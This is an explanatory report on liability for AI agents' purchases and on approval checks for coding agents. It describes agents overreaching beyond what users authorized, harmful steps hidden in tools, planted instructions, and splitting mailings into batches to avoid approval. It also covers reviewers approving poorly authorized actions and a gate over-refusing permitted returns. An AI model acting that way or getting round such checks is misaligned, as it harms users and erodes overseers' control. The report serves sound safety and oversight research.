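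Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who gives payment credentials to a person or an AI is responsible to the bank for what follows. Chargeflow points out that the rules refer to a "person" and says it found no guidance from the US consumer-finance regulator on applying them to software. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price, and concludes that the consumer may have no claim under current interpretation of Regulation E. CBA, which represents American consumer banks, also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

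On either view, a user should not rely on the rules for unauthorized payments to correct an agent's purchase. A user who withdraws an agent's permission to pay should tell the bank as well as the agent's provider. Credit cards are safer than debit cards for these purchases because Regulation Z separately lets consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

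Goodwin expects courts to decide the separate dispute between the user and the agent's provider case by case. The result would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A provider that recorded only that the user ticked a box would have little evidence.

In the UK, a payment is authorized if the payer consented in the way they agreed with the payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss on an unauthorized payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. EU law is similar because the British rules came from an EU directive. In both places, the open question is whether a particular purchase fell within the consent the user gave the agent. The British Treasury consulted on changing these rules until 6 October 2026 and had not responded by mid-November.

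On 11 November the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, only those that meet certain criteria, or none. The agent would always have to ask for confirmation when its provider had a conflict of interest, such as a commission from the seller. Consumers would keep their usual rights even if they chose no confirmation. The proposal is not yet law and wouldn't apply until a year after it entered into force.

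### Payments without a chargeback

These protections depend heavily on how the agent pays.

| Way of paying | When the seller receives the money | How the buyer can recover it if the seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Card | At settlement, usually days after the order | A chargeback, generally within 120 days |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | A claim that the transfer was unauthorized, or legal action |
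| Stablecoin payment through x402 | Almost at once | Legal action, and possibly a freeze by the coin's issuer |

With an instant bank transfer, the sender's bank can ask for the money back but generally can't take it. Regulation E still protects American consumers against unauthorized transfers, but bank transfers have no general equivalent of a chargeback for goods that never arrive. Customers can have less protection for business payments and wire transfers. Goodwin explains that if a bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorized it.

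The cryptocurrency company Coinbase created x402 so that software can pay automatically with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A website responds to an agent's request with a demand for payment, the agent sends a signed payment, and the site supplies what the agent asked for. FBT Gibbons notes that neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse the payment. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only when a court or the authorities request it, so freezing is little help to someone whose agent bought the wrong data.

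Finality matters less if each payment is tiny, but small payments can add up quickly. An agent stuck in a loop that pays one cent per request, ten times a second, spends $360 an hour. A limit of $1 per payment would never stop it, so the user needs a limit on the total. AP2's budget limit could provide this, and AP2 includes a sample that uses x402. The mandate would support a later dispute over a card payment, but x402 has no dispute process, so there the mandate is useful almost entirely for preventing the payment.

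### What reversals cost merchants

There seem to be no public figures yet on how often people dispute agents' purchases. Visa processed more than 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, about 35% more than six years earlier, according to PaymentsJournal's *Visa Streamlines Credit Card Disputes with New Tools*. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for agents' mistakes, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, so such disputes are mixed in with the rest.

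Shops often can't count them either. Chargeflow cites data from the security company Arkose Labs showing that only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried a verified digital signature. Adoption of agent shopping was also still relatively limited in April, according to Fortune (2026). Chargebacks911 has warned that agent payments are developing faster than ways to resolve disputes about them, but this is a prediction from a company that sells dispute services.

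Merchants have reason to worry even without figures, because they pay for most successful chargebacks. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh says that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when there is no record of what the shopper authorized. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that serves merchants, but a survey suggests that issuers have a motive to favor cardholders. In Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026), 76% of issuers said customers used their cards more after winning a dispute that did not involve fraud.

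Contesting a claim can cost more than the order. Visa charges $600 to rule on a dispute the two sides cannot settle, according to Chargeflow, so it would make little sense to take the $180 chair dispute that far. Some claims will also be false, since a buyer who changes their mind can now blame the agent.

A shop with too many disputes can risk losing its ability to accept cards. In the US, the EU and several other regions, Visa normally considers the level excessive when a shop has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they amount to at least 1.5% of its online payments. A shop with 100,000 online Visa payments a month and 1,000 reports and disputes is at 1%. If agents bring in another 20,000 orders and 4% of those lead to disputes, the shop has 1,800 out of 120,000, or 1.5%, though agents account for only a sixth of its orders. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically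 lead to a fine, but Goodwin warns that shops with high rates risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

Merchants are responding partly by collecting better evidence. Payment companies advise them to mark agents' orders, keep the signed mandates and show return terms before the agent completes a purchase. Suresh recommends tracking how often each agent's orders are returned, since even an honest agent can be unprofitable if its users return most of what it buys. Large shops can use their contracts to make the agent's provider cover the loss, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. A small shop can still require a person to confirm any agent order above a certain price. It loses some sales this way, but it finds out what the buyer wants before shipping the goods.

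## Which actions still need a check before they run?

A team with a coding agent can require approval for only some actions, just as a shop can ask a person to confirm only its larger orders. Sandboxes, checkpoints and pull requests cover most of what the agent does, but they do little once it has disclosed information, deleted data beyond recovery, sent a message to an outsider, made a final payment or changed a system that other people are using. A sandbox can withhold the access these actions need, but if the task requires that access, the team has to catch mistakes before the action runs.

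Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions deserve a check. Nobody can recall a thank-you note to a customer, but it rarely does harm, while a wrong price is easy to restore and can cost thousands of dollars in an hour. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly treat reversibility as something to consider alongside severity and authorization. Roughly, a check is worth making when

c × p × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, L is the loss that would remain after any recovery, c is the share of mistakes the check catches and k is the cost of checking. Suppose one message in 500 is wrong, a wrong message to one customer costs the shop $200, and reading a message takes $1 of an employee's time. The expected loss is 40 cents, so even a perfect check isn't worth making. If the message goes to 10,000 customers and a mistake would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $100, and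 a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of mistakes, like the 1,053 testers, would still save $13.60 for each dollar spent.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human prompt | Rare actions whose details the person can judge | People stop reading if there are many |
| Plan approval | Mistakes about what the task is | The plan may omit the dangerous detail |
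| Flat prohibition | Actions the agent never needs | A simple rule often can't describe the action |
| Cancellable delay | Mistakes that somebody will notice soon | Nobody may look before time runs out |
| Second person | Mistakes the first person shares with the agent | It is slow, and both people may be inattentive |
| Automated classifier | Frequent and varied actions | It has to guess what the user meant to allow |

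A team can combine these checks. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "ask rules", which prompt the user before a named action, such as pushing code, while the rest of the session runs without interruption. Plan approval comes earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, edits normally stay blocked until the user accepts a plan, and the user can then let the agent carry it out in auto mode. In that case, the user has seen a risky step only as a line in the plan, if the plan included it.

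"Deny rules" block an action in every mode, even when the user asks for it. But many developers write their prohibitions as sentences in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated from an automated count that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security rules in such files. That estimate is too high, because only 35% of the matches agreed with human labels. Permission patterns can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. Auto mode's classifier reads CLAUDE.md and the user's messages, so a written limit still has some effect. But a limit that the user states only in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session.

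A delay interrupts nobody, but somebody has to discover the mistake before the delay ends. If half of a shop's undiscovered mistakes come to light every two hours, a ten-minute delay would stop about 6% of mistakes and a four-hour delay 75%. Soft deletion makes mistakes easier to discover because the data seems to disappear at once, and its users complain while it is still recoverable. With a delayed e-mail, however, the customers who would have noticed a wrong price haven't received it yet, so an employee or a program has to find the error in the queue.

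A second reviewer helps most when the person who assigned the task has misunderstood it too. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A second inattentive reviewer helps much less, since two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%.

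### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code to run. The second contains edits inside the project folder, which run without a check because the user can review them later in version control. The third contains everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and calls to connected services, which the classifier checks before they run. In the discount-code task, the search and the edit would run immediately, and the classifier would check the command that starts the tests.

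The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model is given the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding.

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Newer versions supply a little of the missing information. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved work in Git, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer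 to the classifier.

The default rules in Anthropic's auto mode block many actions that other safeguards can't correct, such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data outside the organisation. They also block comments that trigger an automatic deployment. The user can override most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Auto mode once blocked direct pushes to the main branch but now allows them, so a team that wants every change reviewed has to protect that branch on GitHub.

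The session continues after a block. The agent is told that the action was blocked and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at either limit, but according to its current documentation, Claude keeps working and the blocked action doesn't run.

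### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for each stage, measured on its employees' ordinary tool calls, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

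The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as approval for a force push, which the user had not mentioned.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the cases leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Most blocks may also be mistaken, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If ten of 10,000 actions are overreach, the classifier will stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless actions.

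In August Anthropic added a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and the gap appeared at every level of severity tested. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

The comparison also leaves out how often Anthropic's system flagged sessions in each mode. If it hypothetically flagged 5% of manual sessions and 15% of auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.32% for manual approval and 0.36% for auto mode, which reverses the result. The published figures don't rule out those flagging rates. An ask rule can make sure that users get the chance to review the high-stakes infrastructure changes that Anthropic advises them to review themselves.

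Independent tests on vague requests gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. Even among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70% of those that exceeded the limits and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, which comes from a very different mix of work.

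### Telling the agent where to stop

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why automated reviewers miss so much. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of support tickets. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't specify this.

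Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit stated neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and part of the software the request covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Excess actions approved, original request | Excess actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
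|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's reviewer approved 82 of 84 excess actions with a stronger model, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

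Stating the limits at the start worked better still. When the agents repeated all the tasks with a sentence stating the limits, they proposed no excess actions in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete. A real user might not think to mention that the folder also holds a colleague's files. A person answering an approval prompt may still catch that omission if the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

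### Running a command before approving it

Even when a request is clear, the command may not show the danger. Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove old build files, and the agent runs "make clean", which does whatever the project's build file specifies. Depending on the project, that could delete temporary files or the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

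*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there and records its effects. A model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

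To test this, the researchers hid a harmful step inside a tool in 102 tasks and made a harmless twin of each task with the same request and command. Claude Code with auto mode caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When Caper replaced its classifier, that fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. In the researchers' own test program, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. The trial run added about half a second per approved command to the roughly three seconds the model typically took to decide.

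Caper suits actions that can only do local damage, such as deletions. It cannot test sending an e-mail to 10,000 customers, because restoring the container would not recall the messages. Wu and colleagues therefore switch off the network during the trial run, and the report lists any attempted connections, such as a build script trying to contact an unfamiliar server. If the task is to send the e-mail, a reviewer still has to read it first.

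### Asking only about what cannot be undone

A team might hope to reduce prompts by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate based on their five levels. It requires approval at R2 and above and leaves other actions to the agent's existing rules. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

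The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the actions for which the gate would have required approval. In some runs, planted instructions had led the agent to do harm, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these. They compared the gate with a simple rule that requires approval for changes but not for reading, and a narrower rule that requires approval only for severe actions.

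| Rule | Harmful actions it would ask about | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about changes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The gate covered more of the harmful actions but did not reduce the number of approval requests. Few changes count as exactly restorable, so asking about the rest means asking about nearly all of them. Saving a copy of a file before adding to it makes the change restorable, but this removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

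All 11 additional harmful actions involved web visits, which look like reading but can also send data out in the page's address. The replay left out another 18 successful attacks because the researchers couldn't link them to a particular action. It also can't show whether a person would have refused any of the 29.

POLAR, from Kang and colleagues, blocks an action outright if it can't find a way to undo it. A person first lists the possible inverses of each tool's actions and gives each inverse a score. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for an inverse, checks conditions such as a cancellation deadline against the current data, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.80. If that person is 95% confident that a booking can be undone by cancelling it and rates the loss from the cancellation fee at 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the booking goes ahead.

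In simulated customer service, POLAR raised average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work. For airline bookings, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two with the highest starting scores got worse. In retail, five of the six got worse, probably because POLAR kept refusing returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. A customer's explicit request is a good reason to allow an action that has no inverse.

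Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR limited to exact inverses. The airline list had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet one model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Wrong labels and small steps

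Gates like these depend on whoever labels the actions. In MCP, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only or destructive, but under the standard these marks should be trusted only if their source is. Waghmare and Sufi compared the marks with their own registry for 481 tools. Using the marks instead of the registry would have removed the approval request for 20 tools and added one for 41. The registry can't reliably show which marks are wrong, though, because its own reviewer often disagreed with it.

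Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown tools as irreversible. This is the safer default, because an irreversible tool labelled harmless would run unchecked. But somebody then has to label the common tools correctly, or users will get many needless prompts for harmless tools and may stop reading them.

Labeling a tool correctly doesn't help if the agent is wrong about the target. The agent at PocketOS thought it was deleting a staging volume, which might well have counted as a minor action. A reviewer can also use the belief that an action is reversible as an excuse to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those that Codex's reviewer should block. In one run by Yang and colleagues, that reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its reasons mentioned that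 the action was reversible, limited or small.

Harm can also build up from steps that each pass the check. Suppose a shop requires approval for any mailing to more than 50 customers. An agent that sends its mailings in batches of 50 can reach 2,000 people in 40 steps without needing approval. A limit of 100 recipients a day would stop it at the third batch. Teams can set similar limits on the total money spent or records deleted. These limits don't catch a leak that takes two different steps, such as reading a password file and then posting a log, so Waghmare and Sufi's gate records what the agent has already read.

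### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system safely. High-risk systems include those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but being able to delete a database does not by itself put an ordinary coding agent in that category.

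The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Reversing an agent's output doesn't always reverse its effects. A recruiter may be able to overturn an agent's rejection of an applicant, but that is little use if the company has already hired someone else. Holding rejections until the recruiter has read them would protect applicants better. Article 14 requires this kind of check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.
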